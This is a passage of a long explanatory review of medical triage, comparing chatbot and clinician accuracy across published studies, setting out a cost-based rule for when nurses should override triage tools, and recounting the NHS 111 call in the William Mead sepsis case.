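The prompt required ChatGPT Health to answer with one of the four letters, rely only on the message, and ask no clarifying questions. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) investigated how much these restrictions affected the result. Working mainly at Macquarie University in Sydney, they gave the 60 published vignettes to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but not to ChatGPT Health, which was not available in Australia.

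The researchers used the original prompt, then had software rewrite each vignette in a patient's words without changing the facts. A doctor checked the rewrites. The models answered the rewritten messages once in free text and once with a single letter. Two language models converted the free-text answers to the four-level scale. The table shows the number of responses that recommended going to the emergency department.

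| Emergency vignette | ChatGPT Health, original prompt | Six models, original prompt | Six models, patient's words, free text | Six models, patient's words, one letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ketoacidosis, with laboratory results | 11 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 16 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 3 or 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma, with measurements | 3 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 7 or 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
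| Asthma, symptoms only | 1 of 16 | 4 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| Under-triage rate | 51.6% | 16.7% | 50.0% | 20.8% |

Two numbers in a cell mean that the two judging models classified the same answers differently.

Every one of the "errors" behind the 50% in free text was advice to be seen the same day, so the figure doesn't confirm the Mount Sinai result. The scale has no level between "within 24 to 48 hours" and "emergency department now", and the judges chose the lower one. The answers were also often conditional. For ketoacidosis without laboratory results, the models typically told the patient to check glucose and ketones, get seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't check. A doctor who reviewed two of the answers to the symptoms-only cases rated both as appropriate and safe.

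Such advice is much better than telling someone to wait two days, but it leaves more room for error than an instruction to go to hospital now, because the patient must read to the end, do the test and judge the result correctly. The Oxford volunteers often failed to take up correct suggestions from a chatbot.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues argue that the headline rate depends heavily on the format of the test. Their evidence is strong, though the direction of the effect varies. In an earlier experiment with their own asthma case, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 responses when it had to choose a letter and in all 25 when it could write freely. With the published vignettes, free text lowered the scores. They have withdrawn their earlier claim that natural conversation generally improves performance. They also acknowledge that each format produced new answers, so they can't fully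 separate a change in the advice from a change in how the judges scored it.

The replication does not rule out a problem with ChatGPT Health. Given the same prompt and measurements, the other models sent the asthma patient to hospital in all 12 responses, while ChatGPT Health did so in 3 of 16. The identical format can't explain that difference. A more likely cause is the product itself, which ran on a smaller model, GPT-5 mini.

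The 17% and 52% rates are also not directly comparable, because the six models saw only the basic version of each vignette, without misleading remarks or obstacles to care. ChatGPT Health made one error on those four basic versions, a rate of 25%. Fraile Navarro and colleagues also ran all 16 variants of the two symptoms-only emergencies on two models. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care every time, but Claude Opus did so in only 16 of 32 responses, and did worse when the message contained a misleading remark. At least one other leading model could therefore have an error rate near 50% on some of these cases under the original conditions.

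Doctors also disagree about the asthma patient. The Mount Sinai physicians considered both versions emergencies, but the doctor in Sydney thought someone who could still speak in full sentences might reasonably be seen within a day or two. If the symptoms-only version is left out, ChatGPT Health's under-triage rate is 18 of 48 (38%), and the six other models made no errors in 36 responses with the original prompt. The disagreement therefore affects how high ChatGPT Health's error rate is, but most of the gap between it and the other models remains.

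### Other chatbots tested in 2026

The rate is much lower for psychiatric emergencies. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) tested models from eight companies in March and April. GPT-5.4 generated 112 vignettes, split equally among four levels of urgency, and a psychiatrist checked them. Another model turned each vignette into a message from the patient or someone else, such as a relative. The chatbots underrated the emergency in 23 of 415 responses, or 5.5% (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 15.9%). When the researchers used the consensus of 50 clinicians as the reference instead, the rate was 8.1%.

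As with the asthma patient, the explanations often correctly described someone as deteriorating badly or no longer able to protect themselves, but justified a lower rating because the person wasn't suicidal or violent. The chatbots reported high confidence in all 23 answers, so their confidence ratings could not have alerted a user to the errors.

The low miss rate came with a lot of over-triage. Of 786 wrong answers, 763 were too urgent, and the chatbots over-triaged 80% of the cases that needed an assessment within a week. Models that missed fewer emergencies generally over-triaged more. Weilnhammer and colleagues found that the models ranked the cases in similar orders and differed mainly in their cutoffs between urgency levels. A developer might therefore correct some of the over-triage by adjusting those cutoffs, without missing more emergencies.

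When the chatbots in this test had no list of levels and recommended a next step in free text, they caught 96% of the emergencies, and the free text did not increase the misses. They had to answer in one sentence and state the timing, which probably left little room for the conditional plans that troubled the judges in Sydney. Several of the researchers work for Microsoft, which sells a health chatbot and paid for the clinicians' ratings.

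Weilnhammer and colleagues also report that OpenEvidence, another AI health tool, under-triaged the Mount Sinai emergency vignettes in 25% of its responses based on symptoms alone and in none of those with measurements. This makes ChatGPT Health's failure to act on the measurements look more like a fault in that product than a weakness of chatbots in general.

*CARE-Bench* (August 2026) examines an earlier stage, when the patient hasn't yet revealed everything. It contains 500 cases rebuilt from medical conversations and consultations, each divided into up to three steps that add to the patient's account. It tested 11 models on 269 steps set aside for testing. The models first received only the patient's words, then the same words with a short instruction to be brief, safe and clear about what to do. GPT-5.5 classified the replies.

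| Model | Urgent cases missed, patient's words only | Urgent cases missed, with the instruction | Care recommended too soon or needlessly, with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15.7% | 9.8% | 56.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.6% | 13.7% | 48.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.7% | 23.5% | 35.0% |
| Gemini Pro | 45.1% | 37.3% | 14.6% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1, a medical model | 86.3% | 56.9% | 44.7% |

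These figures can't be compared with the 52% for ChatGPT Health, because "urgent" here includes both same-day and emergency care. A reply that told the asthma patient to see a doctor today would count as correct, so the test can't detect when a model downgrades an emergency to a same-day appointment. Only 51 steps were urgent, so each one changes a model's rate by about two percentage points.

*CARE-Bench* better shows how models handle vague accounts. At 74 of the steps, the right response was to ask for more information before recommending anything. The models did so only 19.0% of the time when given the patient's words alone and 33.5% of the time when also given the instruction. Their most common mistake was to recommend a non-urgent visit to a doctor. A patient may assume that recommendation is complete and not mention a symptom that would have changed it.

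The scoring may explain part of this, because the classifier had to choose one main action even if a reply both asked a question and recommended care. A length limit may also have cut off some questions at the end of replies. In the Sydney test, 37% of the free-text answers contained at least one direct question.

Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026) studied breathing problems in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, using the most recent models in any of these tests. In July 2026, they asked three chatbots 150 questions through the chatbots' public websites. Fifty of the questions described emergencies. Respiratory physicians who didn't know which chatbot had written each answer compared the free-text answers with a standard fixed in advance.

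| Chatbot | Emergencies under-triaged | Triage advice exact or acceptable in emergencies |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | 8% | 84% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 16% | 72% |
| Grok 4.1 | 22% | 62% |

The rows don't add up to 100%, and the remainder can't be over-triage because no level was more urgent than emergency care. Some answers may have given no clear level of care. If so, the under-triage figures may understate how many patients would have lacked the right advice.

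Xiao and colleagues also asked every question twice, in separate conversations several days apart. ChatGPT-5.5 gave clinically consistent answers to 94.0% of the questions and Grok 4.1 to 84.7%. Patients normally ask once and act on the answer they get.

### What a written case cannot test

Vignettes are cheap and repeatable, and they let researchers test tools on dangerous illnesses without endangering anyone. They are poorly suited to subtle signs, because the writer has already noticed the sign and described it. A vignette about the tired man might begin, "A 74-year-old man with a grey face stops for breath between phrases." This sentence gives the tool two clues that it would probably lack if he typed the message himself.

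Leaving the clues out of the vignette doesn't solve the problem, because the doctors who set the correct answer usually read the same text as the tool. If it describes only a tired man of 74, they may agree that he can wait for a GP appointment, and a tool that gives the same advice is marked correct. The Swiss study shares this weakness even though its patients were real.

A simple formula separates what a vignette measures from what it misses:

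miss rate = r × m₁ + (1 − r) × m₀

Here r is the share of emergencies in which the decisive sign reaches the tool, m₁ is the miss rate when it does, and m₀ is the miss rate when it doesn't. A vignette that includes the sign measures only m₁. As an invented example, suppose a tool misses 5% of emergencies when it receives the sign and 50% when it doesn't, and the sign reaches it in 60% of emergencies. The tool would then miss 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 50% = 23% of emergencies, but a vignette test that includes the sign would show only 5%.

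Ramaswamy and colleagues argue for similar reasons that their own test was lenient, since real users report fewer symptoms and often misapply the advice. Fraile Navarro and colleagues object that the test prohibited follow-up questions, which real patients can answer. Asking a breathless patient whether he can finish a sentence might reveal the missing sign. But the models in *CARE-Bench* often didn't ask, and questions can't reveal a sign that the patient hasn't noticed.

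Several of the newer tests use unusually complete accounts. The messages in the psychiatric test had a median length of 564 words and contained every fact needed to judge the urgency. Xiao and colleagues excluded questions that were too incomplete to support a clinical judgement. These choices make the correct answers more reliable but exclude many of the patients a tool is most likely to misjudge.

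Schmieding and colleagues point out that their vignettes had been public for years, so developers could have adjusted their apps to fit these cases. They also had one research assistant enter every case, although laypeople often differ in how they enter the same case into a symptom checker.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose testing models in conversations with scripted patient answers, so that a model can ask questions before it recommends anything. Such a test would show whether a chatbot asks about a sign that the patient can report, but not whether real patients notice the sign. The script would also contain only the answers its writer had thought of.

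To measure the harm from missing signs, researchers would need to record what patients enter on their own and compare the tool's advice with an examining clinician's judgement or with the patients' outcomes over the following days. The Swiss hospital probably had most of the data for this comparison, since staff examined and treated every patient after the tablet questionnaire.

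## When does a clinician's override improve on the tool, and when does it make matters worse?

Suppose a triage tool recommends a routine appointment for the tired man, but a nurse sees his grey face and thinks he needs emergency care. She overrides the tool if she replaces its recommendation with her own. An override that raises the urgency is an upgrade, and one that lowers it is a downgrade. The case for letting her override the tool is that she has evidence it lacks.

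That argument assumes the clinician will use the extra evidence well. Psychologists have tested this assumption for more than seventy years, and the results are unfavorable to professionals.

### Meehl's broken leg

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies in which trained professionals and simple formulas predicted the same outcomes, such as whether a prisoner would break parole. In all but one, the formula did roughly as well or better. William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 such comparisons in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000). Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Clinicians were substantially more accurate in only 6% to 16% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and they did worse relative to the formulas when the evidence included an interview.

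The finding about interviews suggests that meeting the patient may not improve a clinician's judgment. This is probably because an interview supplies vivid details along with useful ones, and people give the vivid ones too much weight. A formula weights each fact by how well it predicted the outcome in past cases, and it produces the same result from the same facts at any time of day.

Meehl allowed an exception. If a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, anyone who learns that he has just broken his leg should ignore it. The formula has no input for broken legs because they are too rare to show up in the data. Grey skin was also rare among the Austrian emergency patients, so it barely counted in that study's statistics.

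In *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), however, Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl warned that clinicians who may override a formula whenever they like find too many exceptions, and so make more wrong corrections than right ones.

The tired man's colour is a weaker reason to override the tool than a broken leg. A nurse can misjudge it under strip lighting, and some people who look grey are in no danger. If the aim were only to be right as often as possible, she might do better to trust the tool. But sending a dying man home is a worse mistake than sending a healthy one to hospital, and counting correct predictions gives both mistakes the same weight.

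### The cost of each mistake

Let p be the chance that the patient is seriously ill, given everything the clinician knows, including the tool's rating. Let C_over be the cost of over-triaging a patient who isn't seriously ill, and C_under the cost of under-triaging one who is. The clinician can expect these costs:

- if she upgrades the patient: (1 − p) × C_over
- if she leaves the low rating in place: p × C_under

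Upgrading is better when the first expected cost is smaller than the second:

(1 − p) × C_over < p × C_under

Rearranging gives the threshold:

p > C_over ÷ (C_over + C_under)

If one case of under-triage does as much harm as 20 cases of over-triage, upgrading a patient does less harm on average than not upgrading when the chance of serious illness is above 1 in 21, or 4.8%. Suppose that one of 21 patients who look a little grey is seriously ill. Upgrading all 21 causes 20 cases of over-triage, and upgrading none causes one case of under-triage, so the two choices do equal harm.

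The same threshold applies to a downgrade, but the clinician must be right at least 20 times in 21 when she judges that a patient is not seriously ill.

| Cost of under-triage, relative to over-triage | An upgrade must be right at least | A downgrade must be right at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% of the time | 50% of the time |
| 5 | 16.7% | 83.3% |
| 20 | 4.8% | 95.2% |
| 99 | 1% | 99% |

The ratio of 20 is an assumption, and a hospital would have to choose its own. The earlier example with blank fields implied a ratio of 99, because the tool escalated anyone with a risk of at least 1%.

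Most of the upgrades a clinician makes under this rule will turn out to be unnecessary, and they should. A manager who counted only the unnecessary upgrades would see 19 in 20 as poor judgement. But if missing an urgent case does 20 times as much harm as an unnecessary upgrade, she would still be preventing more harm than she caused.

Under this rule, some hunches aren't worth acting on. The Flemish doctors' gut feeling about children was right in 2 of 46 cases, or 4.3%, just below the 4.8% threshold. Acting on it would be justified only if under-triage were more than 22 times as bad as over-triage. Many parents would put the ratio far higher for a child with meningitis, and the 4.3% is uncertain because it rests on only two correct feelings.

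### Combining the sign with the tool's rating

The tool's rating is evidence too, and a clinician who overrides it should not throw it away. Bayes' rule can combine the two:

odds after seeing the sign = odds given the tool's data × likelihood ratio of the sign

The lower the risk that a good tool assigns, the stronger the contrary evidence needs to be to justify an upgrade. Suppose that patients with the tired man's typed answers have a 1% risk of serious illness, or odds of 1 to 99. The threshold of 1 in 21 is odds of 1 to 20, so the nurse should upgrade him if his colour is at least about five times (99 ÷ 20) as common among seriously ill patients as among the rest. If his answers had put the risk at only 0.2% (odds of 1 to 499), his colour would need to be about 25 times as common.

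A common mistake is to count the same evidence twice. If the tool already has the man's breathing rate of 24, the nurse's impression that he is breathing fast adds little, and she shouldn't raise the odds again because of it. His pauses in mid-sentence may add some information, and his colour probably adds more. Similarly, if the tool has already given a more cautious result because a field was empty, she shouldn't adjust again for the same missing value.

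Two simplifications in the rule matter in practice. It treats the harm from over-triage as fixed, but in a full department each unnecessary upgrade pushes another patient down the queue, so the fiftieth upgrade of the night does more harm than the first. The rule also allows only two choices, but a nurse in the room can often do a quick test first. She can put a pulse oximeter on the man's finger, and a reading of 91% would settle the matter in under a minute.

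A quick check is also the best way to downgrade a patient safely. Suppose a tool reports an oxygen saturation of 71% in a pink, chatty patient whose finger clip is half off. A nurse who refits the clip and gets 98% has found an error in the tool's data. This is as close to a broken-leg case as triage usually gets, and a downgrade based on it could easily meet the standard of 20 in 21.

### How often nurses misjudge patients they can see

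Nurses can also miss emergencies in patients they see in person. In *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023) audited 5,315,176 adult visits to Kaiser Permanente's 21 emergency departments in northern California between 2016 and 2020. Nurses had triaged these patients using vital signs and their own judgement.

Five emergency physicians and three emergency nurses defined the correct triage level by what happened later in the visit. For example, a level 3 patient counted as under-triaged if they received a listed critical drug or procedure, and as over-triaged if the visit used fewer than two types of resource.

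By these definitions, the nurses chose the wrong level in 32.2% of visits. They over-triaged 28.9% of all patients and under-triaged 3.3%. Under-triage was much more common among patients who turned out to need a critical intervention. The nurses placed only 65.9% of them at level 1 or 2 and rated about one in three too low. Some patients with septic shock who needed a breathing tube waited at level 3, and some patients having strokes that needed clot-dissolving drugs waited at level 4.

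Error rates also differed between patient groups and between departments. After adjustment for age, illness, vital signs and other factors, Black patients were 18.5% more likely than White patients to be under-triaged, and Black men were 41.0% more likely than White women. Black patients were also slightly more likely to be over-triaged, so the nurses' ratings were less accurate for them in both directions. Under-triage rates differed threefold between the departments.

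Letting nurses override a tool may reintroduce these inequalities. But following the tool wouldn't necessarily remove them, because a model trained to reproduce nurses' triage levels would learn the same pattern.

Some of the disagreement between the nurses and the audit shouldn't count against the nurses. They had minutes to decide, while the audit used data from the whole visit, including any sudden deterioration nobody could have foreseen. Sax and colleagues also acknowledge that their records capture pain, confusion and distress poorly. A nurse who upgraded a patient in severe pain could therefore appear to have over-triaged him if he needed only one scan. The Emergency Nurses Association has since released a new version of the index, which the audit didn't cover.

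Nurses may have evidence that the tool lacks, but the audit also reveals a gap in what they know. Concentrated dextrose, which staff give for dangerously low blood sugar, accounted for more under-triage from level 3 than any other drug. More than half of the patients who received it were taking insulin or a related class of diabetes tablets, so software that reads the list of medicines could have flagged them on arrival.

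AI tools sometimes triage the most urgent patients more accurately than nurses do. Hospital + Healthcare's *Is AI better than doctors and nurses at triaging ED patients?* reports that an AI tool was accurate for 27.3% of patients in the top category, compared with 9.3% for nurses. The researcher, Jukneviciene, said the AI generally tended to over-triage and advised against using it alone.

### What happened when nurses could overrule a tool

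The most direct evidence on overrides comes from a Canadian emergency department where a program applied the country's five-level triage scale and nurses could change the result. According to Physician's Weekly, the nurses changed 19,566 of 229,744 ratings, or 8.51%, and most changes were upgrades.

The researchers compared the nurses' ratings with the program's, looking only at patients whose rating the nurses had changed. On the whole, the nurses had moved these patients in the right direction. Patients whom the nurses placed at levels 4 and 5, the least urgent, were less likely to be admitted, to need an intensive-care consultation or to die than patients whom the program had placed there. At levels 1 and 2, these outcomes were at least as common under the nurses' ratings as under the program's.

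This is good evidence for overrides, but it has limits. A higher triage level may make doctors more willing to admit a patient or call intensive care, which would make the nurses look more perceptive than they were. The comparison is also between groups, so it doesn't show how many individual overrides were right. And the program automated a written scale, which is probably easier to improve on than a model trained on past outcomes. *The effect of training on nurse agreement using an electronic triage system* describes a similar Canadian program, eTRIAGE, which lets nurses give "impression of higher acuity" as a reason for an override.

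In *Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Based Triage Decision Support on Emergency Department Care* (*NEJM AI*, 2025), Andrew Taylor and colleagues studied more than 174,000 visits to three emergency departments in the north-eastern United States. They tested a random forest, a trained model that combines the votes of many decision trees. It recommended a triage level based on the usual triage data and the patient's medical history. The nurse saw the recommendation with a short explanation, said whether she agreed, and then assigned her own level.

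Before the tool was introduced, nurses gave a high-acuity rating to 78.8% of the patients who went on to need critical care. Afterwards they gave it to 83.1%, which cut the share missed from 21.2% to 16.9%, or by about a fifth. According to Jikguard's *What if AI ran ER triage?* (2025), which reproduces a news report on the study, the high-acuity group shrank by almost 9% and the low-acuity group grew by nearly 50%. Nurses were evidently choosing high-acuity patients better, rather than rating everyone as more urgent.

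The study compared the same departments before and after the change, without random assignment. It ran from 2020 to 2023, so seasonal illness, staffing and the pandemic could all have affected the results. Taylor and colleagues also did not establish whether patients were healthier afterwards. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*, a later economic evaluation, lists three of the researchers, Scott Levin, Ben Steinhart and Jeremiah Hinson, as affiliated with Danaher Diagnostics.

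According to Jikguard, nurses who often agreed with the tool generally did better than the tool alone, while those who seldom agreed with it always did worse.

Taylor and colleagues caution that the high-agreement nurses may simply have been better nurses who knew when the tool was right, so the result doesn't show that agreement improves judgement. But comparing each group with the tool alone does suggest whether its overrides helped. When a nurse agrees with the tool, their ratings are the same, so any difference between their scores on the same patients must come from the disagreements. The frequent dissenters' overrides therefore seem to have done more harm than good, while the other nurses' few overrides seem to have helped on balance. This reasoning is less secure if the tool was scored on different patients.

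Dawes, Faust and Meehl would have expected the result for the nurses who often disagreed with the tool. The nurses who often agreed with it but still improved on it are closer to Meehl's ideal, in which a clinician usually follows the formula but recognises the rare fact, such as a broken leg in his example, that makes its prediction wrong.

At Mount Sinai, combining triage nurses' predictions with an AI model's did not significantly improve accuracy in identifying which patients would be admitted. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI can boost triage efficiency in emergency departments, Mount Sinai finds* describes the study, which covered nearly 50,000 visits to seven hospitals over two months. More than 500 nurses made predictions, and the model was trained on over a million earlier visits.

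That does support Meehl's argument, but admission is relatively easy for a formula to predict because it depends heavily on age, past illness and how the hospital usually behaves, all of which a record contains. A sign that changes the right decision for one patient in several hundred could save lives while barely changing an average accuracy score.

### Who was right when doctors and AI disagreed

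Cedars-Sinai, a hospital system in Los Angeles, runs a virtual urgent-care clinic where an AI system questions the patient before a doctor takes over by video. *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, 2025) examined what happened when the AI system and the doctor differed in their recommendations.

A patient answers about 25 questions in a chat of around five minutes. The AI combines the answers with the medical record and suggests diagnoses, tests, prescriptions and referrals. The doctor, who can read these suggestions, sees the patient by video and makes the decisions. If the AI's estimate of whether the patient needs an emergency department falls in a middle range, it suggests only that the doctor consider sending them there.

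The sample contained 461 visits by adults with respiratory, urinary, vaginal, eye or dental symptoms. In 262 of them, the doctor's decisions matched the AI's on every point. Experienced physicians reviewed the other 199 visits and a sample of the matching ones, scoring the AI's recommendations and the doctors' decisions on a scale from optimal to potentially harmful. They rated the AI's recommendations optimal in 77.1% of visits and the doctors' decisions optimal in 67.1%, after weighting to account for the sampling. They judged 2.8% of the AI's recommendations and 4.6% of the doctors' decisions potentially harmful.

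In 111 disagreements, the AI and the doctor received different scores, and at least one of their decisions was inadequate or potentially harmful. The AI did better in 71 of these and the doctor in 40. The table gives the main reasons.

| What went wrong or right | Who did better | Share of the 111 |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor omitted a suitable test or treated without one | AI | 22.8% |
| The doctor departed from guidelines, for example by prescribing antibiotics for a virus | AI | 16.3% |
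| The doctor failed to send the patient to be seen in person | AI | 15.2% |
| The doctor overlooked a red flag or risk factor | AI | 4.4% |
| The AI sent the patient to an emergency department unnecessarily | Doctor | 8.0% |
| The patient's story changed or was inconsistent | Doctor | 6.2% |
| The AI failed to send the patient to be seen in person | Doctor | 5.9% |
| The video visit showed that the AI's diagnosis was wrong | Doctor | 4.4% |
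| The AI overlooked a red flag or risk factor | Doctor | 3.1% |

Only the changed stories and the video findings are clearly "broken-leg" cases, in which the doctor had evidence that the AI lacked. One patient, for example, typed one thing about breathlessness and said the opposite during the visit. Together these two reasons account for 10.6%, or about 12 visits. Most of the disagreements seem to have depended on how well the doctor and the AI used information available to both.

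One of the AI's own mistakes resembles the tired man's case. It overlooked a history of heart failure in a patient with a night-time cough who was breathless lying flat. The patient had reported the symptom and the heart failure was in their background, so an attentive doctor could correct the error without new information.

The direction of the disagreement also mattered. In about 17 of the visits, the doctor should have sent the patient to be seen in person but didn't, and in about nine the doctor rightly avoided an unnecessary emergency referral. Doctors who chose the less urgent option were therefore right roughly one time in three, far short of 20 in 21. In about seven visits, doctors rightly arranged a referral that the AI had omitted. Unnecessary referrals by doctors were too rare to have their own category.

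These counts are small and rough. They leave out disagreements in which both choices were acceptable, and they mix emergency departments with specialist clinics, where missing a needed referral to an ear, nose and throat specialist is hardly 20 times as bad as making an unnecessary one. Still, the pattern fits the cost rule, under which a downgrade needs much stronger justification than an upgrade.

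The study favours the AI in several ways. K Health, which makes the system, paid for the research, and its employees helped score the cases. The scorers knew which recommendations came from the AI. They read a transcript of each visit instead of watching the video, so if a doctor had sent someone to hospital because the patient looked ill, the scorers could not see why. Zeltzer and colleagues also chose symptoms on which the AI was already known to be accurate, and excluded 133 visits in which it had withheld its recommendations. Those were the visits in which the need for emergency care was least clear.

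It is also unclear how many of the disagreements were true overrides. Doctors had to scroll down to see the AI's suggestions, and nobody recorded whether they did, so some may have contradicted a suggestion they never saw.

### A contest on the same text

In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, published in *Science* in April 2026, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1 model and two experienced doctors the same written information about 76 patients from a Boston emergency department. At the triage stage, the model listed the exact diagnosis, or one very close to it, for 67.1% of the patients, compared with 50.0% and 55.3% for the doctors, according to epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026).

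That is 51 patients for the model, and 38 and 42 for the two doctors. The doctors who scored the lists didn't know who had written them. In an earlier version of the study with 79 patients, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), the model's lead over the better doctor shrank from about 11 percentage points at triage to about four by admission, when the notes contained more.

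The earlier version also lists what the text contained at triage: age, sex, vital signs, chief complaint, the triage nurse's note, a presumptive diagnosis and the acuity level the nurse had assigned. A nurse had looked at each patient and written down her opinion before the model started. Information about a grey face would have reached the model and the doctors only if she had recorded it.

Brodeur and colleagues gave the doctors and the AI the same text and compared how well each reasoned from it. Because the doctors weren't at the bedside, the experiment couldn't test what they would have gained by being there. It also didn't measure how often the decisive sign reaches the tool, which is part of the earlier formula for missed emergencies.

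The task also differed considerably from triage. All the patients had been admitted to a medical ward or intensive care, so nobody had to decide who could safely go home. The two doctors were specialists in internal medicine, not emergency physicians, and they were asked for up to five diagnoses instead of a level of urgency. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, similarly objected that the model had provided second opinions but had not made decisions in real time or managed patients.

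In a separate test with 18 written cases, Brodeur and colleagues measured how many of the diagnoses that a doctor must not miss appeared in the first list. This is closer to measuring the danger in under-triage. The model's median score was 92%, which was not significantly better than the doctors' scores.

The Boston result does weaken the case for an override by a clinician who has read only a chatbot's summary and has neither spoken to the patient nor seen him. She has no decisive fact that the tool lacks. If she disagrees, she is relying on her own reading of the same text, and in Boston the model's judgments from the same text were better than the clinicians'.

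A reviewer need not always defer to the tool. When Srirag and colleagues gave newer models and expert clinicians the same triage conversations, the clinicians chose the right level far more often. Boston's model named the illnesses of people sick enough to be admitted, while Srirag's models ranked urgency, and a model can do the first well but not the second. A reviewer who sees that a chatbot has failed to account for a stated symptom has a sound reason to correct it, wherever she is.

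### Wrong advice that doctors accept

Clinicians can also fail to override a tool when they should. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence. Researchers can measure it by deliberately giving doctors wrong advice.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan. All of them had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to check its answers. Each doctor worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

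Doctors who received only unaltered advice scored an average of 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning. Those who received advice with errors planted in three cases scored 73.3%, and the gap was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If the whole loss came from those three cases, it was about 28 points on each. The doctors did not have to follow or even read the advice, and they had been taught that it could be wrong.

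The trial was small and used cases on paper. A larger American experiment had similar results. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Sarah Jabbour and colleagues showed 457 hospital clinicians descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute breathing failure. Without AI, the clinicians judged the cause correctly 73.0% of the time. Each clinician then saw three cases with predictions from an ordinary model and three with predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased, for example so that it predicted pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. The researchers randomly chose which clinicians also saw explanations of the predictions.

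| Prediction shown to clinicians | Change in their accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 |
| Ordinary model, with an explanation | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model, with an explanation | −9.1 |

Without explanations, the biased model did nearly four times as much harm as the ordinary model did good. The explanations were images highlighting the parts of the X-ray behind the prediction. The biased model's images often highlighted areas unrelated to the lungs' condition, which should have been a warning. Showing the explanations recovered only about two points of the loss, which could be due to chance.

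These findings complicate the hopeful reading of Taylor's study. A nurse who agrees with the tool 95% of the time may be an excellent judge of when it is right, or she may have stopped checking. A hospital can't tell which from her agreement rate, and can find out only when the tool makes a serious mistake.

Both trials used written cases or images rather than putting doctors in a room with patients, so they also left out what clinicians notice in person, which matters most for subtle signs. If a nurse hears the tired man stop for breath, that is harder to ignore when the tool gives him a low rating than a description on a screen. It might protect her from automation bias, or she might decide that the software has already taken his breathing into account, but neither trial tested this.

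## Are clinicians free to override, in practice and in law?

A nurse who hears a patient stop for breath can act on it only if her job allows her to. NHS 111 calls are usually answered by a Health Advisor with no clinical qualification, who often doesn't recognise that there is anything to object to. In an American emergency department, the patient is heard by a registered nurse, whose employer may have rules about how she responds to an alert. Some American nurses say they recognised a problem but had to follow the software anyway.

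### What a Health Advisor may do

According to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department of Health and Social Care*, the NHS Pathways licence specifies ten weeks of training for Health Advisors, including supervised practice. Their main option when in doubt is to escalate the case to a more senior or better-equipped person, which staff call the complex call process.

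NHS England (2025) describes when a Health Advisor should involve a clinician. The triggers include medicines, medical procedures or terminology that complicate the triage, three "not sure" answers, and the advisor's feeling that she has reached the limits of her knowledge. The training motto is "If in doubt, shout." The licence requires a clinician to be available at all hours for an immediate "warm transfer", in which the caller stays on the line.

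On paper, that threshold is low, because a Health Advisor doesn't have to prove that the software is wrong or suggest a better answer. But she does have to feel doubt, and she may not know enough medicine to feel it. She can easily count three "not sure" answers, but she needs experience to recognise that a baby's cry sounds wrong.

### The death of William Mead

William Mead died of sepsis in Cornwall on 14 December 2014, aged 12 months, after a chest infection that several doctors had not recognised as serious. His mother had phoned NHS 111 at about 4 pm the previous day. The call lasted 14 minutes and ended with a recommendation that a health professional speak to her within six hours.

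NHS England's *Root Cause Analysis Investigation Report* (2016) reconstructs the call from the recording and shows how much information a listener can hear without it changing the software's result.

| Subject | What the call adviser could hear | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| "Is he fighting for every breath?" | No, but his breathing was slightly more laboured and he had an inhaler | The adviser did not ask enough about it |
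| "Is he limp or floppy?" | Not floppy, but limp, and his arm flopped down if someone lifted it | The adviser did not ask more |
| Crying for longer than an hour | He had cried for 45 minutes, was now calmer, and was "just staring into space" | The adviser chose "no" |
| Temperature | High for a day and a half, and now lower than expected | The script did not treat a sharp fall as a warning |
| William's cry | Audible throughout the call | The script did not cover it |

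The adviser also wrote in the notes that William was in severe pain, which his mother hadn't said. When the script reached abdominal pain later in the call, the adviser chose "no". A "yes" would have shortened the target from six hours to two. "Not sure" would have had the same effect as "no", so the script treated an unknown sign as an absent one.

Call advisers learned in training to keep to the scripted questions and to probe answers that needed exploring. The investigators found no serious failing in the adviser's decisions, but thought the mix of symptoms and recent illnesses should have marked this as a complex call. That judgement is easier to make with the recording and a post-mortem available.

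The investigators said that a clinician who took the original call "might" have recognised from the cry that a child was in distress. They said that a doctor who phoned back within two hours would have heard the crying and "probably" recognised that William needed urgent care. BBC News' *NHS 111 'missed chances to save sepsis baby William Mead'* applies "probably" to a medic taking the 111 call, which makes the case for replacing call advisers with clinicians sound stronger than the investigators made it.

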